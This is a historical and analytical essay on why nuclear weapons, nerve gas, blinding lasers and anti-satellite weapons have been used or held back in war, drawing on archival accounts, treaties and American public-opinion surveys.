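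The two accounts differ on what leaders themselves believed, and the evidence on that is mixed. In 1948 Truman told his officials that the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women and children, and that they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Eisenhower and Nixon both talked as though it were an option like any other, at least when frustrated. A case in which a nuclear strike promised a large gain, no one could retaliate, and the leader refused anyway would show which account is right, but nobody has found one. The years before the first Soviet test in 1949 come closest. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the United States, the only country with the bomb, responded with an airlift. But it had only about 50 bombs, and attacking would have meant starting a third world war over a city it could supply by air.

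Schelling's convention is the hardest explanation to test on these occasions, because leaders would refuse to use nuclear weapons whether they were following a clear line or a strong taboo. The convention does explain why the size of the weapon made so little difference. Several of the rejected plans involved small weapons on military targets, and leaders treated them as just as momentous a step as attacking a city.

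### What Americans say they would support

If a taboo had spread through society, ordinary people should refuse to use nuclear weapons even when doing so would help their side. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this in *Atomic Aversion* by having Americans read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear bomb. Respondents chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike, both of which would kill about the same number of civilians. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose to 39 percent when the conventional strike's chance fell to 70 percent, and to just over half when it fell to 45 percent.

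Those who opposed the nuclear option mainly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against America or its allies. This reason is closer to Schelling's and Paul's explanations than to the idea of a taboo.

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino then tried a much harsher scenario, modelled on the choice that defenders of the Hiroshima bombing say Truman faced. In the scenario, described in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017), Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, loses 10,000 soldiers and stalls. The president can press on to Tehran and lose 20,000 more American lives, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. The polling company YouGov ran the survey in July 2015, and different respondents read about different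 strikes.

*Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (Stanford News, 2017) reports that about 60 percent of Americans surveyed would approve if the president killed two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 soldiers. Tannenwald's critics usually quote this figure, which is the highest. Only 48 percent preferred that strike themselves, because approving of a decision a president has already made is easier than choosing it.

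The newest version, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), gave 2,957 American adults the same basic story in autumn 2024 and varied how many troops would die in the ground war.

| Strike on an Iranian city | American deaths expected without it | Year of survey | Preferred the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 100,000 killed | 20,000 | 2015 | 67% |
| Nuclear, 100,000 killed | 20,000 | 2015 | 56% |
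| Nuclear, 2 million killed | 20,000 | 2015 | 48% |
| Nuclear, 100,000 killed | 40,000 | 2024 | 50% |
| Nuclear, 2 million killed | 40,000 | 2024 | 36% |
| Nuclear, 100,000 killed | not mentioned | 2024 | 14% |
| Nuclear, 2 million killed | not mentioned | 2024 | 15% |

Only the type of weapon differs between the first two rows, so the gap between them measures aversion to nuclear weapons as such. The gap is 11 percentage points, which shows some aversion, but less than a taboo in the ordinary sense should produce. Most respondents in 2015 had no strong objection to killing 100,000 civilians, whatever the method.

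Support was lower in 2024 even with twice as many American lives at stake. Americans may have become more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but the two surveys used different panels, so the drop could also come from who answered. The 2024 survey recruited paid volunteers online, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Comparisons within that survey are more reliable. Support rose steadily with the number of American troops at risk, and it hardly differed between the two death tolls until that number reached 8,000. Among people who had first seen only the strike that would kill two million, support for a nuclear attack rose from 28 to 40 percent once they could choose a strike that would kill 100,000 instead. An adviser could therefore influence a president's decision, deliberately or not, by how he presents the options.

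*The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020) challenged the bleakest reading by repeating a key question from the 2015 survey with variations. It concluded that Americans believe strongly that targeting civilians is wrong and that most would probably oppose it in real life. In a published exchange, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino restated their finding that the commitment to sparing civilians is shallow. Their 2025 study, however, found that a warning about precedent lowered support for nuclear use even after people had read the counterarguments, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

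The surveys weaken the version of the taboo explanation in which leaders hold back because their own voters would never forgive them. Leaders may still feel the taboo themselves or fear other countries' reactions, and the surveys don't rule this out because respondents aren't responsible for a real decision. Pauly later studied records of Cold War games in which American officials acted out crises, and found that players worried about both retaliation and looking like warmongers.

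### The neutron warhead

If nuclear weapons go unused mainly because they destroy too much, one that did less damage beyond its target should have been easier to use. The neutron warhead, which the American physicist Samuel Cohen worked out in 1958, was an attempt at such a weapon. Its radiation could kill tank crews through their armour, while its weaker blast would do less damage to nearby towns. The obvious use was against a Soviet tank attack on West Germany.

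In 1977 a newspaper report that the US Army wanted neutron warheads for its short-range missiles and artillery caused an uproar, especially in Western Europe. Opponents called it a bomb that killed people and spared property. Their more serious complaint was that a commander would find it easier to use, and that its use would make the war a nuclear one. President Carter put off production in 1978. President Reagan went ahead in 1981 but kept the finished warheads in the United States because European governments did not want them. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush decided to scrap America's short-range nuclear weapons on land, and the army retired the warheads soon afterwards.

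Opponents of the neutron warhead objected that it blurred the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, which was Schelling's argument, whether or not they had read him. But their campaign doesn't explain why the army never fired one in battle. Soviet tanks never attacked, and the threat they posed had mostly gone by the time Bush got rid of the warheads. The only real opportunity to use them was the 1991 war with Iraq, and American forces destroyed many Iraqi tanks without them. The neutron warhead is better evidence that political opposition can keep a weapon away from where an army would use it than that anyone refused to fire it in battle.

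Three of the six weapons on the list that no state has used in war are the thermonuclear bomb, the intercontinental missile built to carry it, and the neutron warhead. Whatever kept states from using one of them probably kept them from using the others, so they are closer to one case than three. Counting them as one would cut the unused share of the list from 19 to 13 percent but leave the median wait before first use at just under three years.

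### The position in 2026

Nuclear-armed states have fought several recent wars without using nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, with what Bunn describes as the first large-scale air combat, missile and drone strikes between nuclear powers. The United States and Israel began Operation Epic Fury, their attack on Iran, on 28 February 2026, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Information Disorder and Irregular Warfare*. Neither country used a nuclear weapon against Iran, the enemy in Sagan and Valentino's scenario. Russia has not used one in Ukraine either, in a war that is nearly five years old.

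The treaties on nuclear weapons are in much worse shape. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it (UN News, *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’*, 2026). The treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright has 75 member states, but no nuclear-armed country has joined. Evans (2026), in *The threat of nuclear weapons is greater than ever*, counts more than 12,200 warheads in nine countries, all of which are modernising or enlarging their arsenals. Some of the newer American weapons have low explosive power or better guidance, which revives the argument about the neutron warhead. Small, accurate warheads would weaken a taboo based on the number of civilians killed, but not Schelling's line, provided that governments still agree where it is.

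Eighty-one years without use is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1 percent each year, the world would still have had a 44 percent chance of reaching 2026 without another attack. At 3 percent a year, the chance would have been about 8 percent. The record therefore makes a high yearly risk unlikely, but it can't distinguish a risk of 1 percent from Bunn's illustrative figure of 0.1 percent. The risk has probably also varied from year to year. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at about one in three, and if he was roughly right, most of the danger since 1945 has come in a few short periods.

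## Why was nerve gas held back in the Second World War and used in the 1980s?

Nerve agents went unused for longer than any other weapon on the list that countries have eventually used in war. A German chemist discovered the first of them, tabun, in 1936. Germany made thousands of tons of it during the Second World War but never fired any, even in defeat. Iraq used tabun against Iranian troops in 1984. Explanations for why states hold back are easier to test for gas than for nuclear weapons, which no state has used since 1945, because we can compare the states that held back from using gas with those that didn't.

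### From insecticide to stockpile

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, made the nerve agent tabun on 23 December 1936 while looking for new insecticides. According to *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, a spilled drop gave him a headache, narrowed his pupils and made it hard to breathe. Nerve agents block the enzyme that switches off signals from nerves to muscles, so the muscles seize up and the victim suffocates. Tabun has no colour and almost no smell, and it can kill through the skin as well as the lungs.

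A 1935 decree obliged the company to report the discovery to the army, which saw its potential at once. Two years after the discovery, Schrader made sarin, which he found to be ten times as toxic as tabun, according to von Hippel (2022). In 1939 the German high command ordered Otto Ambros, another IG Farben chemist, to build a tabun factory. It opened in 1942 at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau, and used concentration camp prisoners as forced labour. By the end of the war Germany had made at least 12,000 tons of tabun but only about 60 tons of sarin, according to *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents*.

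The Allies knew nothing about Germany's nerve gas. The U.S. War Department told American troops in a wartime bulletin that Germany's gases did "not differ materially" from those of other powers.

### Why Germany held back

On 15 May 1943 Ambros flew to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia for a meeting on gas, which he later described at his trial before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. He told Hitler that Germany was making less than half of what the General Staff wanted of most gases. Hitler asked what the other side had. Ambros replied that countries with plenty of ethylene, a raw material for mustard gas, could probably make more of that gas than Germany. Hitler said that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros said he had good reason to think that other countries knew about it too, because chemists had published on it as early as 1902 and sarin appeared in patents. He warned that if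 Germany used these gases, its enemies would soon make far more of them.

He was wrong about what the Allies knew. Von Hippel suggests that the lack of articles on related chemicals in American scientific journals misled him, when American censors were holding back research on the insecticide DDT.

Ambros had a motive to present himself as the man who talked Hitler out of using gas, although the judges accepted that he had played a part. Even in Ambros's account, Hitler did not seem to want to use gas. The pressure to use it came from Joseph Goebbels, Martin Bormann and Robert Ley, three of the Nazi party's most powerful men, and their side pressed for it again in August 1944. The mistaken belief about tabun may have strengthened Hitler's existing reluctance.

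Germany would have had reason to fear retaliation even without that mistake, because mustard gas dropped on its cities would have done serious harm. In a broadcast on 10 May 1942, Churchill promised to use Britain's air power to spread gas warfare across Germany if Hitler used gas against the Russians. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told the Nuremberg court that military circles opposed using the new gases because the Allies controlled the air, according to Papers Past's *War Crime Trials*.

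Germany was also badly prepared. When the war began, many of its latest agents were not ready to be fired or dropped, according to Legro's *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000). Raw materials were short, and Germany's early victories made gas seem unnecessary. Gas would also have contaminated ground that Germany's own fast-moving troops had to cross. Germany lacked enough gas masks for its civilians, and its army relied on horses, which are hard to protect from gas.

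These reasons are much weaker for 1944, when Germany was on the defensive and had plenty of tabun. An American chemical warfare expert concluded after the war that German gas could have delayed the Normandy landings by six months.

Many accounts add that British mustard gas had temporarily blinded Hitler in 1918. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas, but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* finds little or no solid evidence that this influenced his decision not to use nerve gas. Any horror of gas he had did not stop him from having millions of people murdered with it in the extermination camps.

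By March 1945, Hitler should have been less afraid of retaliation. Speer wrote to him that month, recalling Hitler's statement that if the war was lost, the nation would perish too. But the army used scarce transport to move its chemical stocks out of the Allies' path instead of preparing a last gas attack, so that no accident would give the Allies an excuse to use gas. When an accident at a depot contaminated the surrounding area on 18 April, the army recommended telling the Allies where the stocks were, and Hitler refused. One historian has suggested that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end and that his officers did not carry them out. If so, the officers' reluctance did more than Hitler's fear to prevent gas attacks in the final weeks.

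### How close the Allies came

In 1940, when Britain expected a German invasion, the head of the army, Sir John Dill, proposed using gas on the landing troops. The Herald reports that his own chief of staff replied that some people would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won". Another general warned that Britain would lose a moral advantage and invite retaliation on a crowded island. Churchill backed Dill, but Germany never invaded.

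Churchill raised the subject again on 6 July 1944, after V-1 flying bombs had killed about 2,700 people in Britain. The historian Barton Bernstein describes the episode in *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985). Churchill asked his military chiefs for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He said he would use it only if it was life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year. In that case he wanted to drench the cities of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, with gas. He thought it absurd to consider morality, since both sides had used gas in the previous war and attitudes to weapons changed like the length of women's skirts.

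The chiefs reported on 26 July that gas would take aircraft away from ordinary bombing and would not be decisive. They thought Germany would probably retaliate against England, and perhaps against prisoners of war. Churchill gave way three days later, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

Lewis (2013), in *Churchill and Gas*, a letter to *The Times*, argues that Britain's military chiefs alone decided against using gas, that they did so on purely military grounds, and that mutual deterrence kept both sides from starting. But Churchill had told the chiefs to leave morality out, so its absence from their report is weak evidence that they had no moral objection. They also didn't know that Germany had tabun, a nerve agent. If they had judged gas militarily worthwhile, Britain would have started a gas war against the only country with nerve agents.

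Roosevelt was much more opposed to gas than Churchill was. In June 1943 he declared that the United States would under no circumstances use it "unless they are first used by our enemies", although his country had never ratified the treaty banning its use. His known opposition discouraged some military planners from studying the option. After Japanese troops inflicted more than 3,400 casualties on the Americans at Tarawa, a Pacific atoll, the head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service asked to use gas against Japan. The army refused because it feared that Germany might respond with gas when the Allies landed in France.

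Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that worry. Japan had made about 7,500 tons of chemical agents, compared with about 135,000 for the United States. General George Marshall, the head of the army, thought gas was no less humane than flamethrowers and proposed using it on dug-in Japanese troops. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded in the Pacific, agreed. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, replied that Roosevelt had ruled it out. Marshall apparently never took the plan to Truman, and the war ended that August. In its last weeks, the United States dropped atomic bombs on two cities, though Marshall had wanted to try the bomb on a military target first. American leaders were still wary of using gas on soldiers at the time.

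Bernstein thinks Truman might well have yielded if the war had dragged on. *Preparing for Poison Warfare* similarly argues that historians have underestimated how close the Allies came to starting chemical warfare.

### What the Geneva Protocol banned

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which the United States had not ratified, banned the use in war of poisonous gases and similar materials, and of bacteriological weapons, but not making or storing them. It had no inspectors or penalties. It bound its members only in wars with one another, and many of them formally reserved the right to answer gas with gas, so in practice it was a promise not to use gas first.

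Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the Geneva Protocol owed a good deal to chance. In 1899, delegates at The Hague accepted a ban on gas shells largely because they thought it unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas warfare officers in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding, and frightened the public so much that a ban became popular. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed a ban through against the advice of a committee of experts, who thought that only gas attacks on cities and other large groups of civilians could be limited. Other governments agreed partly because they thought they were only repeating earlier promises. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

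### Military culture or a norm?

Jeffrey Legro and Richard Price both think that fear of retaliation is not enough to explain why armies held gas back. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, looks at what Britain and Germany did after accidents and reports of enemy gas. If each side was only waiting for an excuse, or was afraid of being second, any of these incidents might have started a gas war. His examples include:

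- In September 1939, Polish troops blew up a bridge with mustard gas mines, injuring 14 German soldiers, two of them fatally. German commanders assumed that Poland's high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using it as propaganda.
- In summer 1941, German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and 12 soldiers had mustard gas wounds. The army decided that it lacked objective evidence.
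- In 1942, the British army had reports that left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, but preferred to ignore them. In 1944, when British India was no longer at risk, the military chiefs still would not accept the evidence.
- In December 1943, German aircraft hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The gas killed at least 83 servicemen and an unknown number of civilians. The Allies tried to hide what had happened, so doctors at first did not know what they were treating.

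Legro argues that gas went unused because neither the British nor the German army liked it. Many British officers resented the civilian chemists and special companies that came with gas in the First World War, and looked down on technical soldiers. German officers wanted to win by fast movement, and gas slowed operations down. Armed services played down incidents that might have led them to use a weapon that did not fit their idea of how to fight, but an incident could become a reason to escalate when the weapon did fit, as bombing did for the Royal Air Force.

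Price, in his work with Tannenwald, instead credits a norm against using gas, much like the nuclear taboo she describes. They ask why armies should have feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiary bombs, which killed far more people in that war and which both sides kept dropping. They answer that politicians and the public already saw gas as a weapon that decent countries should not use. They argue that the norm also helped keep armies from preparing for gas as they did for tanks and aircraft, whereas Legro attributes this neglect to armies' own habits and beliefs.

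Legro can reply that people between the wars also condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, but those limits soon collapsed. Condemnation was evidently not enough without an army that disliked the weapon. His account struggles more with the Pacific in 1945, when the head of the American army wanted to use gas and Japan could barely have retaliated. The navy and air force preferred their own methods, which fits Legro's account, but Leahy objected on moral grounds and invoked Roosevelt's pledge. Legro observes in a footnote that American troops burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers while some people thought gas illegitimate for the same job, a distinction that is hard to explain without some kind of norm.

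EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on the Allies and gas, is more sceptical. It interprets her evidence as showing that leaders gave legal reasons for not using gas but held back for other reasons. Britain and the United States worried about world opinion, but might have used gas if they had thought it necessary. The conditions Churchill set in 1944 for using gas support this interpretation for Britain. It explains Roosevelt less well, because he publicly committed himself to a rule that no treaty imposed on his country.

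The Cold War also counts against the argument that fear of retaliation prevented the use of nerve gas. In the 1950s the United States produced more than 16,000 tons of sarin, and the Soviet Union later made thousands of tons of nerve agents. The Americans then fought in Vietnam, and the Soviets in Afghanistan, against enemies who could not have replied in kind. Neither is confirmed to have used nerve agents, although the United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and accused the Soviet Union of using gas in Afghanistan.

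### When the victim could not reply

| User and victim | Weapons | Could the victim reply in kind? | How outside powers reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | mainly mustard gas | no | sanctions over the invasion, none added for gas |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | mustard and other gases, plague | no | an American warning, never carried out |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | mustard gas, tabun, sarin | no, at least in the early years | condemnation without penalties |
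| Syria against rebel areas, 2013–18 | sarin, chlorine | no | threats, forced disarmament, later missile strikes |

The pattern in the third column is as strong as four cases can show, and the same states held back against stronger enemies. Italy did not use gas against British forces in the Second World War, and Japan used almost none against the Americans. However, a list of gas attacks leaves out wars such as Vietnam, where the stronger side had gas but didn't use it against a weaker enemy. States that could not retaliate were much more vulnerable to gas attacks, but even against them such attacks were not likely.

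Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the Geneva Protocol. Price and Tannenwald report that the Italians defended themselves by saying that Ethiopia was not worthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Price and Tannenwald argue that European governments put colonial wars in a separate category, which helps explain why the gas attacks in Ethiopia did not lead to gas warfare in Europe. The League of Nations had already imposed weak sanctions on Italy for the invasion, and lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

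Japan had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it. In June 1942 Roosevelt threatened to retaliate "in full measure" if Japan went on using gas against China. Reports of scattered attacks continued, but he and his advisers blamed local commanders and did nothing. Japan also ran the largest biological weapons programme to reach the battlefield. Its Unit 731, based near Harbin in occupied Manchuria, killed thousands of prisoners in experiments, and in 1940 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the Chinese city of Ningbo. After the war the United States shielded the unit's scientists from prosecution in return for their data.

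Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and was soon on the defensive against massed Iranian infantry. It started using mustard gas in 1983 and used tabun in February 1984 at Majnoon Island, in the border marshes. *Advances in toxicology and medical treatment of chemical warfare nerve agents* reports that the tabun attack poisoned several thousand people and killed more than 300 within half an hour, though casualty figures from this war are uncertain. Iraq made only about 210 tons of tabun during the 1980s, less than a fiftieth of Germany's wartime output, so Germany did not hold back for lack of tabun.

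United Nations experts confirmed in March 1984 that mustard gas and tabun had injured Iranian soldiers. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons without naming Iraq. The United States publicly blamed Iraq, but restored full diplomatic relations with Iraq in November because it did not want Iran to win. Iraq had learned that it could use nerve agents with almost no penalty. It later used sarin, and in March 1988 its aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand civilians.

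Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, when its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics that they were living "on a civilized continent". Price and Tannenwald note that Iraq still claimed to support the general ban, whereas Germany in the First World War had argued openly that gas was no crueller than shells. They take this as a sign that the norm had grown stronger. Gas had certainly become harder to defend in public, but Iraq still used it against Iranian soldiers.

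In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq still had chemical weapons but did not use them on the American-led coalition, which had hinted at a devastating response if it did. The speed of the ground war and the damage to Iraqi communications probably mattered too, but the change in Iraq's behaviour since the 1980s fits deterrence better than a new reluctance to use gas.

### What the 1993 convention changed

Governments dealt with biological weapons first. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 and the work on toxins in February 1970, according to the National Security Archive. A 1972 treaty banned making or holding such weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining.

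The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, closed most of the gaps in the Geneva Protocol. Members may not make, hold or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, even in reply to a gas attack or against a non-member. They must declare and destroy their stocks and accept inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The United States destroyed the last declared stocks in July 2023. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined.

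The convention also removed the threat of retaliation with chemical weapons, which probably did much to deter the use of nerve gas in the Second World War. The main deterrent is now punishment by other means, which outside powers must be willing to carry out.

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its forces fired sarin into rebel-held suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) notes that this attack prompted the United States to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but it had not declared everything. Its forces used chlorine repeatedly, and in April 2017 they used sarin again, killing more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.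 The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase used for the attack, and struck Syria again with Britain and France a year later.

Some critics thought it strange to single out gas when other weapons killed more people. Price replied that the taboo can be worth upholding even if gas is not a worse way to die (Duck of Minerva, *Taboo or Not Taboo*, 2013). The response to Syria's use of gas was far stronger than the response to Iraq's in 1984, which is some evidence that the norm had gained force. But the politics also differed, since Washington had wanted Iraq to hold out against Iran, while Syria was an ally of Iran and Russia.

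In May 2024 the United States accused Russia, a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops, and imposed sanctions. Russia denies the accusation. Missile strikes like those on Syria would have meant attacking a nuclear power.

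## Why have blinding lasers and anti-satellite weapons stayed out of combat?

Besides three kinds of nuclear weapon, three weapons on the list have no confirmed use in war: lasers built to blind people, weapons that destroy satellites, and the Active Denial System, an American heat ray. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, when armies had only a few prototypes and doubted their value. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, countries with anti-satellite weapons rarely fought an enemy that relied on satellites. In that war, Russia has jammed signals instead of destroying satellites. American commanders had the Active Denial System in Afghanistan in 2010 but sent it home, largely because of how its use would look.

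### Lasers built to blind

A laser far too weak to burn through metal can still destroy a retina, because the eye focuses the beam to a point. Binoculars and gunsights concentrate it further, so soldiers who are watching or aiming at the enemy are most at risk.

By 1995 the United States had run at least ten programmes for lasers that could blind, most of them little known even inside the armed forces, according to Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The closest to production was the Laser Countermeasure System, a 42-pound weapon that fitted onto an M-16 rifle. The Army wanted about 2,500 of them and said they were for finding and disrupting enemy optics, but Army lawyers wrote that within 1,000 metres the laser could permanently blind someone using binoculars. In September 1995 Human Rights Watch reported that the Chinese company Norinco had shown a portable laser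 at an arms fair in the Philippines that spring and advertised it as a way to injure people's eyesight.

Armed forces had a few chances to use early laser weapons before there was a treaty on blinding lasers. Britain sent one to the Falklands in 1982 to dazzle Argentine pilots but did not use it. The United States sent two types to the 1991 Gulf War, the vehicle-mounted Stingray and the portable Dazer, and Human Rights Watch found that troops used neither. The Army said the ground war had been too short to try out Stingray. The clearest case of restraint came in Somalia in early 1995, when American marines brought a laser called Saber 203. Its makers intended it to dazzle people temporarily, but senior defence officials stopped the marines from using it at the last minute. One official admitted to "some qualms" because the military had so little experience with such weapons.

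### How the ban came about

Doswald-Beck (1996) worked on the campaign against blinding lasers as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross, and describes it in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference in 1986 to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Most governments thought the weapons were science fiction. The Red Cross then brought together experts on lasers, eyes, war wounds and law for four meetings between 1989 and 1991.

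Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Campaigners replied that most wounded soldiers recover, but nothing can replace lost sight. Human Rights Watch also doubted that the lasers would save lives in an ordinary battle, because a blinded soldier is easier to shoot. Campaigners also worried that small, portable lasers would spread quickly to guerrillas and terrorists.

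The American and Chinese lasers helped the campaign by showing indifferent governments that the weapons were real. In January 1995 the United States was still the only country openly opposed to any agreement. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, thought the trouble a ban would cause for legitimate lasers would outweigh any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in support of a ban. On 31 August the Pentagon approved a contract for 50 prototypes of the rifle laser. The next day Perry prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently.

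On 13 October 1995, a conference in Vienna added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states now also discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol took effect in July 1998.

### What the protocol bans and allows

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. The ban protects people with unaided sight and people wearing glasses or contact lenses. Members may not transfer such weapons to anyone, and they must take feasible precautions against blinding people with their other lasers. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to being unable to see at 20 feet what a normal eye sees at 200.

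The protocol leaves several things legal:

- Making and keeping blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections.
- Rangefinders and lasers that guide weapons to a target, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident.
- Lasers used against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this can't excuse firing at a person with binoculars, since the beam would do nothing to the binoculars and would blind the person deliberately.
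- Dazzlers, which overwhelm a person's sight temporarily.

Whether a laser dazzles or blinds depends partly on distance. One medical specialist warned that a laser strong enough to dazzle at the end of its range would blind people closer to it. When the protocol took effect, Human Rights Watch suspected, in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998), that the Pentagon was turning some of its older blinding lasers into dazzlers that could still blind, though less obviously.

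Doswald-Beck calls the ban on blinding lasers the first since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used on the battlefield. That may not be quite right. According to Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters*, the CIA wrote in 1987 that the Soviet Union had deliberately blinded Chinese troops in 1969 and later Afghan fighters, though the CIA has blacked out the details. A former Soviet soldier also described blinding Afghans with a laser on his vehicle. Soviet troops more likely misused ordinary rangefinders than used lasers built to blind.

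No one has confirmed a breach of the protocol since it took effect. The United States complained in 2018 that lasers from near a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured two of its pilots, and in 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coastguard ship of temporarily blinding sailors. China rejected both accusations. Neither incident happened in a war or left anyone permanently blind, so neither would clearly have breached the protocol.

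### Did the ban work, or did armies give up little?

The rifle laser is the best test, because the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the programme on 5 October 1995, during the Vienna talks. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, John Gresham blames the stigma attached to laser weapons. But the Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman said the weapon was of little real value and so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. Human Rights Watch had also found many sceptics in the armed forces who thought accurate conventional weapons made lasers unnecessary. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million without fully fielding a single system.

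Soldiers had complained about the weapon's weight in field tests in summer 1994, but the Pentagon still ordered 50 prototypes five weeks before it cancelled the programme. What changed in those five weeks was the policy, so the campaign probably explains why the programme ended when it did. But an army that badly needed the weapon would have fought harder for it. The United States insisted on keeping its rangefinders, its target designators and the right to attack optical equipment, and got all three. The protocol is good evidence that governments will give up a marginal weapon before it spreads, but weak evidence that they would give up one they value.

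### Weapons that destroy satellites

The earliest American anti-satellite weapons were nuclear missiles. In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The radiation damaged or destroyed a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to National Geographic's *There's a Space Weapon Circling the Planet. Here's What We Know* (2026). From the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, the United States kept nuclear-armed missiles on a Pacific island to attack satellites. The Soviet Union built a satellite that caught up with its target and exploded beside it. The weapon first worked in 1968, and the Soviet Union ran about 20 tests before stopping in 1982.

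Later tests mostly used missiles that hit the satellite directly, with no explosive needed at such speeds.

| Date | Country | Target | Height | Catalogued debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 1985 | United States | working research satellite | about 550 km | about 285 pieces |
| Jan 2007 | China | old weather satellite | about 860 km | about 3,500 |
| Feb 2008 | United States | failed spy satellite | about 250 km | about 175 |
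| Mar 2019 | India | satellite launched as a target | about 280 km | about 130 |
| Nov 2021 | Russia | dead spy satellite | about 480 km | about 1,800 |

Every country in the table destroyed its own satellite. As of early December 2026, no country is known to have physically destroyed another country's satellite.

Jamming and cyberattack, by contrast, are common. A jammer drowns out the radio signals to or from a satellite, and the satellite works normally again once the jamming stops. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries developing ways to interfere with satellites, and finds that only non-destructive methods are in use in current wars. Hours before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack that Western governments blamed on Russia disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite internet service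 but left the satellite itself unharmed. *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit* (Dinner, 2026) reports that an American general described one of his operators waging "electromagnetic warfare against a determined adversary". If jamming counted as an anti-satellite weapon, the first use in war would have come by 2003 at the latest, when Iraq tried to jam American satellite navigation.

### Why nobody has shot one down

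For most of the 58 years since the Soviet success, anti-satellite weapons had few wartime targets. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other, and the enemies they did fight had few satellites or none. An enemy could buy commercial satellite images, but there were easier ways to prevent that than attacking the satellites. In 2001, for example, the United States bought exclusive rights to the best commercial images of Afghanistan.

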